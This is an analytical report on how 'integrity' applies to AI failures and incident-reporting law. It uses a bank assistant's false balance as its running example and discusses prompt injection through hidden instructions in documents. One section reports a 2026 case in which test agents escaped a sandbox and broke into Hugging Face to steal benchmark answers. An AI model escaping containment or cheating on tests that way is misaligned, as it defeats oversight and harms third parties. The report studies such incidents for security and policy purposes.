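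Outsiders could see that Grok was behaving strangely, but only xAI could say whether it had authorised the change. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks for about 16 hours. This time xAI blamed an update to the software that fed instructions to the model, but did not call the update unauthorised. The distinction made no difference to people reading the posts. A definition that depends entirely on the operator's permission also gives the operator a reason to blame an embarrassing decision on someone acting without authorisation.

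### Whose authorisation counts

Now suppose the bank's managers approve a change themselves, after proper review. A lender pays the bank to refer customers, so the managers tell the assistant to recommend that lender's loans to anyone short of money, and not to mention the payment. The customer with £240 asks how to cover her £900 rent. Every figure in the assistant's answer is accurate, including her balance, but it recommends the loan even though the bank's own overdraft would cost her less.

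On the conventional view, integrity depends on the operator's authorisation. The bank owns the system, so the bank decides what the intended system is, and the recommendation has integrity in the strict sense. This view is practical because an investigator can settle the question by checking the bank's approval records. It also matches the history of the idea, since Clark and Wilson's rules protected a company's assets and accounts, not its customers.

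The opposite view is that integrity depends on what the person relying on the answer intended, which is how Forough and colleagues define execution integrity. By that definition the advice lacks integrity, because the customer did not intend to consult an advertisement. Taken literally, the definition is too demanding, because users have never seen most of the instructions their assistants follow and would have no opinion about many of them, such as a rule to write dates with the month first. It becomes workable if the test is what users could reasonably expect, as it already is in the broad sense of integrity. A customer can expect a bank to promote its own products, but can hardly expect that an outside lender has secretly paid for the advice.

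Ottenheimer and Schneier's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* supports both sides. They define integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data "without authorization", and by that definition the bank would not have violated it. But contextual integrity, the fourth kind they describe, depends on people's expectations. One example they give of its failure is an image generator that showed white men as chief executives regardless of what the user had asked for. No outsider had tampered with the generator, so they must have judged it against the user's request.

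A third possibility is to compare the system with what its operator has said in public. Banerjee and Aarne's definition suggests this approach, because it covers secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. If the bank has promised impartial advice, the paid recommendation breaks that promise, whoever approved it. The weakness is that a company can avoid making promises or disclose the payment deep in its terms.

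| Change | Judged by the operator's permission | Judged by users' reasonable expectations | Judged by public commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an invoice alters a balance | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| An employee bypasses review and slants the answers | Failure | Failure | Failure if it departs from the published instructions |
| The bank secretly takes money to recommend a loan | No failure | Failure | Failure if the bank promised impartial advice |
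| The bank states the payment beside the recommendation | No failure | Usually no failure | No failure, unless the bank promised to take no payments |

The operator's permission is the right test for the bank's security staff, who have to find out whether someone has interfered with the assistant. The customer needs a different test, because under this one the bank, the party most able to mislead her, cannot violate integrity. Her complaint about the secret payment is about deception, and the law dealt with deceptive selling long before it dealt with AI. Calling the deception an integrity failure adds something only when someone outside the bank can check the assistant against a fixed standard.

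Published instructions, such as those xAI promised, could provide that standard. They would show the customer whether the bank had told its assistant to favour a lender, but only if they were the instructions the assistant actually used. Hardware attestation could confirm this if it measured the prompt as well as the model. Attestation would still not reveal a preference that the bank had trained into the weights.

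## How well the triad classifies AI failures

A bank that logs its AI assistant's failures needs categories for them, and confidentiality, integrity and availability are the obvious candidates. Useful categories cover the failures that happen and separate different kinds. Two people should put the same failure in the same category, and the category should help them find a remedy.

Researchers can measure how far two people agree with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that happen by luck:

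κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two security officers each sort the same 100 failures and agree on 90, when they would have agreed on 45 by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.82. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If one officer uses integrity in the strict sense and the other in the broad sense, they will disagree about every invented balance, however carefully they work.

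### NIST's four attacker goals

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attackers' goals. For predictive AI, such as a filter that flags suspicious payments, they list three:

- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- **Integrity violation:** the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker.
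- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data or weights. Traditional security taxonomies would call this a loss of confidentiality.

For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. Suppose a customer tricks the bank's assistant into explaining how to forge a cheque, an attack known as a jailbreak. The victim is whoever accepts the forged cheque. None of the three original goals describes this well, because the explanation is accurate and reveals nobody's records, and other customers can still use the assistant.

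The fourth goal still overlaps with the second. The bank did not intend its assistant to teach forgery and the attacker wanted it to, so the jailbreak also meets the wording of an integrity violation. The extra category is useful because the two kinds of failure can need different remedies. The bank can respond to a jailbreak by suspending the customer's access. Suspending access would not help when the assistant follows a hidden instruction in a plumber's invoice, because the customer is the victim.

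The taxonomy's index lists prompt injection by the user under all four goals. A hidden instruction in a document can make an assistant summarise the document wrongly, forward private emails, or carry out a long and useless task before it answers. Vassilev and colleagues would classify these results as an integrity violation, a privacy compromise and an availability breakdown, respectively. An investigator who knows only how the attacker got in therefore can't name the category, and often has to infer the attacker's goal from the damage.

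The taxonomy also excludes failures that have no attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw, so it does not classify the invented balance of £1,240. An older scheme, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), covers both intentional and unintentional failures, but it classifies only the intentional ones by which part of the triad they compromise.

### When wrong answers amount to an outage

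In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) observed that attacks on integrity and availability have similar goals and methods. They considered availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". A model returns some output for any input it can process, and only the system around it can be out of service. An attack on the model's own availability therefore usually means making its outputs useless.

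*Security Matters* (2018), another survey, distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks by the errors they cause. In an integrity attack, a classifier misses things it should catch. In an availability attack, it also raises so many false alarms that it becomes unusable. Suppose the bank's fraud filter checks 10,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. An attack that gets one fraudulent payment past the filter violates integrity. An attack that makes the filter block 4,000 honest payments violates availability, because the bank has to switch the filter off.

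But each of those 4,000 blocks is also a wrong output. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concede in a footnote to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that the usual attacks on availability result from violating the integrity of outputs on a large scale. They still call these availability attacks because the field had adopted that usage. It gives the two security officers no rule for classifying an attack that blocks 40 honest payments, or 400.

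Gradual decline causes the same difficulty. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, treats a system as unavailable if it keeps learning while in use and loses its original quality. An officer who counts any system that is switched on as available would log the same decline as an integrity problem.

Slow answers are easier to classify. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes attacks in which a single input of ordinary size triggers a huge amount of computation. The prediction often stays the same, so a monitor that checks only the quality of answers may miss the attack. Limits on the number or size of requests may also fail, since one ordinary request is enough, but a limit on the computation each request can use would help. Classifying the failure as one of availability distinguishes it from a wrong answer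 and points towards this remedy.

The bank will go back to an earlier version of the fraud filter and look for the corrupted data whether it calls the 4,000 blocks an integrity or an availability failure. A simpler rule would reserve availability for late or missing answers and count wrong answers as integrity failures, however many there are. That rule departs from the research literature, but two officers using it could classify the same failure the same way.

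### What AI vendors accept as security reports

Many technology companies publish policies on how outside researchers can report security flaws, and some pay for reports through bug bounty programmes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 96 had no channel for reports and only 48 mentioned problems specific to AI. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages from the policies and reached a kappa of about 0.82, which indicates good agreement on the categories.

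The table shows how often the policies that mention a problem accept reports of it.

| Problem | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
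| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. The numbers are so small that one more vendor accepting hallucination reports would double that rate. Of all 264 vendors, fewer than 4% explicitly accept reports of prompt injection and fewer than 1% explicitly accept reports of hallucination. Most of the others don't mention these problems, so researchers have to guess whether they can report them.

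Vendors mostly accept poisoning and reject hallucination, which fits the view that security requires an attacker. But most of the policies that mention jailbreaking exclude it, even though it always involves an attacker. Vendors give more practical reasons for their decisions. According to Piao and colleagues, Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. Meta excluded problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently, and Amazon saw no clear security impact in some issues with a model's output.

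These reasons reflect how a security team works: it reproduces a flaw, works out whom it could harm and fixes it. A fabricated answer may not appear again, and no single patch prevents the next one. Paying for each report would also be expensive, since almost anyone can get a model to make something up. The policies are therefore good evidence of which reports a security team can handle, but weak evidence of what integrity means.

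Vendor policies still usually cover problems described in the terms of traditional security, such as data access or system integrity, which were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. However, when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents, they found that most incidents involved unsafe content rather than the technical weaknesses that vendors concentrate on. A bank that logged only what vendors accept as vulnerabilities would therefore miss many AI incidents.

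### Google's and Microsoft's rules

Google's bounty programme for AI excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems as "content-related", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants these reported through the feedback tools in its products instead. The programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or persistently deny service. These correspond to integrity, confidentiality and availability, but applied to accounts and data instead of the model's words. The highest reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products.

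If the bank adopted these rules, a hidden instruction that made the assistant transfer £200 to a stranger would presumably qualify for a reward. An instruction that only made it report a false balance of £1,240 would not, even though the customer might lose more money by relying on that figure.

Microsoft counts prompt injection as a security vulnerability and rates its severity by its effect on security. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. It is rated "important", one grade lower, if the user first has to click on something. Microsoft also lists manipulation of the model's output as an effect. The false balance caused by a hidden instruction therefore counts as a security vulnerability for Microsoft, but not in Google's programme.

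Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, as either in or out of scope, with no severity rating. Its "Information Integrity" content category covers false, misleading or incomplete content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". That definition excludes the unintended errors that Schneier wants the word "integrity" to cover. An invented balance fits neither of Microsoft's groups well, because no attacker manipulated the assistant and nobody meant to deceive the customer. Microsoft says its list is not exhaustive, so it could still accept a report.

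Confidentiality produces disagreements too. Vassilev and colleagues list extracting a system prompt as a privacy compromise. Microsoft says that it is not a vulnerability.

### What the proposed extensions add

Parker expanded the list of security properties from three to six in 1995, and researchers have since proposed further changes to suit AI. Some divide integrity into parts, while others add new properties alongside it.

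*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides integrity into four parts and assigns controls to each:

- Model integrity means that nobody has planted a backdoor in the weights. The book recommends testing the model's behaviour, signing the model and recording its origin.
- Output integrity concerns fabrication, which the book calls "a normal failure, not an attack". The controls are grounding checks and human review before anyone relies on an answer.
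- Provenance integrity requires an unbroken record of where material came from, from training through to the answer.
- Semantic integrity means that the model keeps behaving as its developer intended, whatever the language or phrasing of a question, and as time passes. The control is continuous adversarial testing in the languages that people actually use.

This division helps people choose remedies, which the single word "integrity" does not, but failures within one part can still need different fixes. In an example from the book, an insurance assistant answers a question about water damage from a burst heater. The answer could be wrong because the model invented a rule or because the search didn't find the clause excluding such damage. Improving the search would fix only the second problem.

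*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and adds several properties to the triad for agents. An agent has goal integrity if it pursues the objective that its user authorised. It has state and knowledge integrity if nobody has changed its memory or other stored information without authorisation. It has action and authorisation integrity if it stays within its permissions. A false balance planted in the memory of the bank's assistant violates state and knowledge integrity, and an invoice that makes the assistant pay a stranger violates action and authorisation integrity.

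The action property draws attention to combinations of permissions. An assistant may have permission to read statements and send emails without being authorised to email a customer's statement to a stranger. Checking each permission separately would miss this violation. Baek and colleagues accept that one attack can violate several properties, and also record which part of the agent it affected and which boundary it crossed. An investigator learns more from this record than from a single label, but has to make more decisions, which creates more chances to disagree with a colleague.

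Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, adds trust and autonomy to the triad. Trust means having good reason to believe what an AI system asserts, and autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they use it. Autonomy covers failures the triad misses, such as an assistant that gives only accurate figures but pressures a customer into taking a loan.

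The case for trust is weaker because Aydin also redefines integrity and availability. Integrity becomes the protection of accurate reasoning against manipulation, and availability requires reasoning to stay good enough to use, so three of the five properties concern the quality of answers. Aydin illustrates trust with invented citations and availability with answers that omit vital facts, but both examples could reasonably fall under integrity.

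Aydin's experiments are relevant to remedies. In 12,180 trials on seven models, Aydin compared how often attacks succeeded with and without a defence, and scored the defence as

η = 1 − (success rate with the defence)/(success rate without it)

A score of 1 means that the defence stopped every attack, and a negative score means that attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The scores ranged from 0.96 to −1.35. For example, if planted falsehoods misled a model in 40% of trials without a defence and 94% with it, the score would be 1 − 0.94/0.40 = −1.35. The lowest score came from prompts that told a model to verify claims, but similar prompts had no measurable effect on some other models. Identifying the failure correctly was therefore not enough to choose a defence, because the right choice also depended on the model. The trials lasted only minutes to hours and used simple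 measures, such as whether a citation's identifier was valid, and Aydin acknowledges that they may have missed subtler failures.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose five kinds of integrity in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. One is epistemic integrity, which a system has if it presents its evidence, sources and uncertainty faithfully enough for people to judge how far to rely on it. Suppose the bank's assistant skips the ledger lookup, guesses a balance of £240 and happens to be right. The answer is correct, but the assistant lacks epistemic integrity because it stated a guess as fact. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, among other remedies, showing the exact passages that support an answer, distinguishing evidence from inference, and declining to answer when the evidence is weak.

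Distinguishing kinds of integrity also makes trade-offs visible. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that letting a model search for documents can make it more accurate but also expose it to hidden instructions. Their last two kinds stretch the word until it means little more than being in good order. Organisational integrity is an institution's ability to check and overrule its AI systems, and ecosystem integrity is the health of the wider information environment. Kasneci and Kasneci present the framework as a perspective and do not measure how common these failures are.

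*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) takes a more conservative approach by keeping the triad as its definition of security and making security one of six dimensions of trustworthiness. A bank that did the same could compare its AI log with its other security records, but would need another place to record failures that aren't security problems.

### Eight failures under three schemes

The table classifies eight failures at the bank under the strict and broad senses of output integrity and under NIST's scheme. The last column gives the most direct remedy.

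| Failure | Strict sense | Broad sense | NIST's scheme | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model invents a balance of £1,240 | No failure | Failure | Outside its scope | A program copies the balance from the ledger |
| 2. A flipped bit changes the ledger to £1,240 | Failure | Failure | Outside its scope | Checksums and backups |
| 3. A hidden instruction makes the assistant report £1,240 | Failure | Failure | Integrity violation | A program copies the balance from the ledger |
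| 4. A hidden instruction makes the assistant send a statement to a stranger | Failure | Failure | Privacy compromise | Label checks before sending |
| 5. A saboteur alters the fraud filter's training data, and it blocks most honest payments | Failure | Failure | Availability breakdown | An earlier version, then retraining on clean data |
| 6. An attacker ties up the servers, and a correct balance arrives ten minutes late | No failure | No failure if the balance is still current | Availability breakdown | A limit on computation per request |
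| 7. A customer tricks the assistant into explaining correctly how to forge a cheque | No failure | No failure | Misuse enablement | Better refusals, or suspending the customer |
| 8. The assistant suggests costlier loans to customers with foreign names, a pattern learned from its training data | No failure | Unclear from a single answer | Outside its scope | Comparing answers for similar customers, then retraining |

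Only the third failure counts as an integrity failure in all three columns. The strict and broad senses differ on the invented balance and may differ on the biased advice. NIST's scheme differs from both because it requires an attacker and gives leaks, outages and misuse their own categories.

These categories don't closely match the remedies. Copying the balance from the ledger prevents both the first and the third failure, although NIST's scheme covers only one of them. It wouldn't prevent the second, because the ledger itself is wrong, even though all three are integrity failures in the broad sense. The third and fourth failures have the same cause but fall into different NIST categories. Label checks would stop the assistant from sending the statement, but by default they would let a false balance reach the customer.

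The bank would do better to record the effect and the cause of each failure separately. The triad describes most effects reasonably well, whether something leaked, was wrong or was late. The cause might be invention by the model, a fault, poisoning or a hidden instruction. An engineer who reads "integrity, invented by the model" knows where to start, but one who reads only "integrity" might look for an intruder who doesn't exist.

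The last two failures are hard to classify even in a log with both columns. The explanation of how to forge a cheque is correct, so it doesn't violate integrity in the broad sense. Stretching "expected use" to exclude harmful answers would make it a violation, but integrity would then include most of AI safety. NIST's category covers the answer only because the customer got around a restriction. If the bank had set no restriction and the customer had simply asked, the same answer would do the same harm but fit no category in NIST's scheme.

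The biased advice is harder to detect. Every figure in it may be accurate, and a costlier loan may suit some of the customers who hear about it. The bias appears only when someone compares many answers, for example by sending the assistant the same question hundreds of times and changing only the customer's name. The broad sense of integrity applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't cover this pattern. Courtney and Ware's definition could cover it if the bank applied the definition to the assistant as a whole and made equal treatment part of the expected quality. Microsoft's content category for such cases, "Fairness", describes the problem more clearly than integrity does.

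## Which integrity incidents must already be reported

A bank that logs a wrong balance may also have a legal duty to report it. Several laws mention integrity or alteration, but each adds its own conditions, such as a breach of security, a theft of data or serious harm. To compare them, suppose the bank is subject to all the laws below.

### Altered personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR requires organisations to report personal data breaches, which include alterations of data as well as leaks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Personal data breaches* defines a breach as a security incident that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Since 2014, EU regulators have classified breaches by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability,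 and they call an unauthorised or accidental alteration an integrity breach. A fraudster who changes a customer's balance from £240 to £1,240 causes an integrity breach even without copying any records.

The GDPR's definition first requires a breach of security, which excludes the invented balance because nobody got past a safeguard. A flipped bit in the ledger is easier to include, because the definition covers accidents and the GDPR counts the continuing integrity of computer systems among the aims of security. The hidden instruction is harder to classify, because the attacker's text got past the bank's defences but changed only an answer, not the stored record. The definition covers data that an organisation transmits or "otherwise" processes as well as data it stores, so a regulator could treat the false answer as an alteration.

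The bank must document every breach. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of one, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the bank must also tell her without undue delay. Financial loss counts as harm, so if the altered ledger leads to one failed rent payment and a fee, the bank would probably have to tell the regulator but might not have to tell the customer.

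The European Commission has proposed raising the first threshold to the level of the second. According to LexBlog (2025), organisations would notify regulators only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* adds that everyone would use a common reporting template. The EU's data protection authorities supported the new threshold and deadline in February 2026, according to the slides for *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

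These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the other EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). If the Commission's version passes, the bank may no longer have to tell anyone about a single altered balance, though it would still have to keep a record.

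### Telling others about a correction

Article 19 of the GDPR applies even when there has been no breach. An organisation that corrects someone's personal data must send the correction to every recipient of the original data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients were.

Suppose the bank's assistant drafts a letter to a letting agent and invents a balance of £1,240. The customer notices and has the bank correct the letter. The bank must then tell the agent, even though nobody attacked the assistant and the error may have done no harm. The duty would be the same if a fraudster or a faulty chip had caused the error.

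Article 19 doesn't help until somebody finds the mistake. It refers to corrections made under a person's right to have data rectified, so it is less clear that it covers an error the bank finds and fixes on its own. It doesn't require the bank to tell the customer that an earlier answer she saw was wrong. Like the accuracy principle, it applies only to data about people.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a narrower duty of this kind. A company that regularly supplies information to credit bureaus must promptly send the bureau a correction when it determines that something it supplied was inaccurate or incomplete. This applies even if the customer hasn't asked for a correction.

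### State breach laws and stolen data

Every US state has a data breach law, and many of these laws mention integrity. California's defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information. Because the definition requires acquisition, a fraudster who edits a balance without taking a copy doesn't trigger California's duty to notify, even though the edit damages integrity. New York's law also covers unauthorised access, so it could apply to an intruder who opens a record to change it.

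State breach laws also cover only a narrow set of data types, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Typical examples are a name with a Social Security number, or an account number with the code that unlocks the account. A bank balance by itself usually isn't covered.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, as of January 2026, on 50 standard questions. It found that 36 of the 51 jurisdictions require a report to the attorney general or another state agency. Only 20 set a deadline in days for telling consumers, ranging from 30 to 60, and the rest use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". California adopted a 30-day deadline in 2025. Among California notices from the previous five years for which Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had both dates needed to check, only about 10% would have met that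 deadline.

None of the 50 questions covers whether altering data is enough to trigger a notice, although others cover passports, paper records and fingerprints. The remedies are also designed for theft. Six jurisdictions require companies to provide free credit monitoring or identity theft protection, which would not help a customer whose balance someone had changed.

Most of these laws might not apply to the bank anyway, because 42 jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. These institutions report security incidents to federal regulators, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse says the regulators do not publish the reports.

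### Rules for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. Under DORA's detailed rules, data loses integrity when an unauthorised change makes it inaccurate or incomplete, and loses authenticity when an incident undermines the trustworthiness of its source.

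Firms must report only major incidents. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and also meets one of two further conditions:

- an intruder gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses; or
- the incident crosses at least two of a list of thresholds. One is effects on more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or on more than 100,000 clients. Another is costs and losses above €100,000.

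The firm must then send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must also inform them without undue delay.

One invented balance would fall far below these thresholds. If a bad update made the assistant invent balances for 150,000 customers, the bank would cross the threshold for clients and perhaps the one for losses. The definition also requires that an incident compromise the "security" of the bank's systems, so the bank would still have to decide whether unreliable answers do that. The detailed rules on integrity refer to unauthorised changes to data.

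US bank regulators adopted a broader definition in 2021. Their rule covers any occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. It doesn't mention an attacker or a lack of authorization, and the regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours, but only if the incident is serious enough, for instance because it disrupts services to a material portion of customers. The 150,000 invented balances would fit this definition more easily than DORA's, provided the bank accepts that a false answer harms the integrity of information. The rule doesn't require a bank to tell the customers who received the false answers.

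### Critical infrastructure in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, also requires covered organisations to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Covered incidents include those that cause a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an information system or network.

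In April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed rules to carry out the act. Under the proposal, an intruder who modifies or destroys information on a system causes a loss of integrity. Whether the loss is substantial depends on factors such as its type, volume, impact and duration. The loss must actually have occurred, so near misses don't count.

In one of CISA's examples, a communications company would have to report a cyber incident that caused it to transmit false emergency alerts. This example involves false output rather than damaged records. CISA lists it as a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations, which is a separate ground for reporting from loss of integrity.

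The underlying event must still jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", as in Title 44's definition of an incident. A hidden instruction planted by an outsider easily meets this condition, but a balance invented by an authorised model doesn't, and the phrase fits a worn-out chip awkwardly. The act also requires reports to describe the "unauthorized access", where applicable, which suggests that Congress mainly had intruders in mind.

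None of this binds private companies yet. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and sent one to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text was not public. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA at that point.

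### Announcing that published accounts are wrong

Since 2004, US securities law has required companies to warn investors about errors in their published accounts, whatever the cause. Under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, a company must file a public notice within four business days if its board or an authorised officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on the accounts because of an error. The notice must identify the accounts and briefly describe the facts behind the conclusion. A similar duty applies when the company's auditor reaches that conclusion.

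Suppose an AI tool helps prepare the bank's quarterly accounts and adds a large amount of fictitious income. Once the board concludes that the accounts are unreliable, the bank must announce it, even if the board doesn't yet know whether the error came from the tool, a fraudster or a clerk's typing mistake. Of all these duties, this one comes closest to integrity in the broad sense, because it depends on whether people can still rely on the information.

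The rule is workable partly because accountants have a settled definition of error, which includes making arithmetical mistakes, misapplying accounting rules, and overlooking or misusing facts that existed when the company prepared the accounts. An estimate that later turns out wrong is not an error if the company made it properly. If the bank forecasts £10 million of bad loans and loses £15 million, it normally updates the estimate without withdrawing its old accounts. The same distinction would separate an AI system that misreports today's balance from one whose reasonable forecast turns out wrong.

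The size of the error also matters, because a company can usually correct a small one in its next accounts without filing this notice. One customer's false balance would never be large enough to require it. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission added a separate item to the same form for material cybersecurity incidents, which it defined as *unauthorised* occurrences. That item therefore depends on a lack of authority rather than on an error, as this notice does.

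### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
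- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

A "malfunction" doesn't require an attacker, so a fabricated answer can qualify if it does enough harm. The third outcome also covers biased decisions, which fit poorly into the triad. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the act. If the bank's credit-assessment system illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the provider could have to report it. The balance assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not cover it.

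The duty will have little practical effect for some time. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

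### Modified weights under three state AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest and most capable ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define the term identically. Developers must report within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours in New York.

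| Critical safety incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals the model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

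The first category is the only one that expressly covers modified weights. Suppose an intruder edits a frontier model's weights so that every bank using it reports false balances. This is an integrity failure, but the first category doesn't cover it if customers lose only money. The second category could apply only if the losses passed $1 billion and the incident also met the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk. If the developer noticed the change before anyone used the model, it wouldn't have to report the incident under either category.

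Other ways of changing a model's behaviour fit the first category poorly. Poisoned training data alters the weights, but the developer makes that change itself by training on the data, so it is doubtful whether the change is unauthorised. An employee who rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions, as xAI said had happened with Grok, doesn't change the weights.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow these categories are. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own internal test. Arnold and Llerena reconstruct what happened:

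1. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access.
2. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet.
3. They broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any express instruction from a person.

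The break-in was mainly a loss of confidentiality for Hugging Face, but it also threatened the integrity of OpenAI's results. If nobody had noticed, the agents' score would have reflected stolen answers instead of the skill the test was meant to measure.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The first three categories of critical safety incident do not apply because they require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. The fourth would have required a report only if the incident met all of several conditions.

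The first condition is deception of the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which may qualify. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts don't establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition is easier to meet because, although the agents were in a test, OpenAI had designed it to elicit attacks on a set task in a controlled environment, not on a real company. The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

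The analysis also identifies a circular problem. A developer or regulator often needs a detailed investigation to tell whether a model was deceptive or risk has increased, but a report is supposed to provide that information. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

CISA's proposed rule would apply to the organisation that suffers an incident rather than the model's developer, so the question of deception would not arise. OpenAI's agents had no lawful authority to enter Hugging Face's systems. The proposal exempts good-faith testing, but only when the system's owner has asked for it. But Hugging Face would have to report the incident only if it counted as a covered critical infrastructure organisation and the damage was substantial.

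### The wrong balance under each law

The table applies these laws to the five causes of the false £1,240. The middle columns show whether each law covers that kind of event, and the last column shows what else must be true before a duty arises. The flipped bit is in the ledger.

| Law | Invented balance | Altered ledger | Flipped bit | Planted page | Hidden instruction | What else the law requires |
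|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, breach notification | No | Yes | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | A risk to the customer |
| GDPR, Article 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A correction, after the bank gave the figure to someone else |
| California breach law | No | Only if the fraudster also took data | No | No | Only if it also leaked data | A listed type of personal data |
| DORA | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | A major incident |
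| US bank regulators' rule | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Serious disruption or loss |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Substantial impact; not yet in force |
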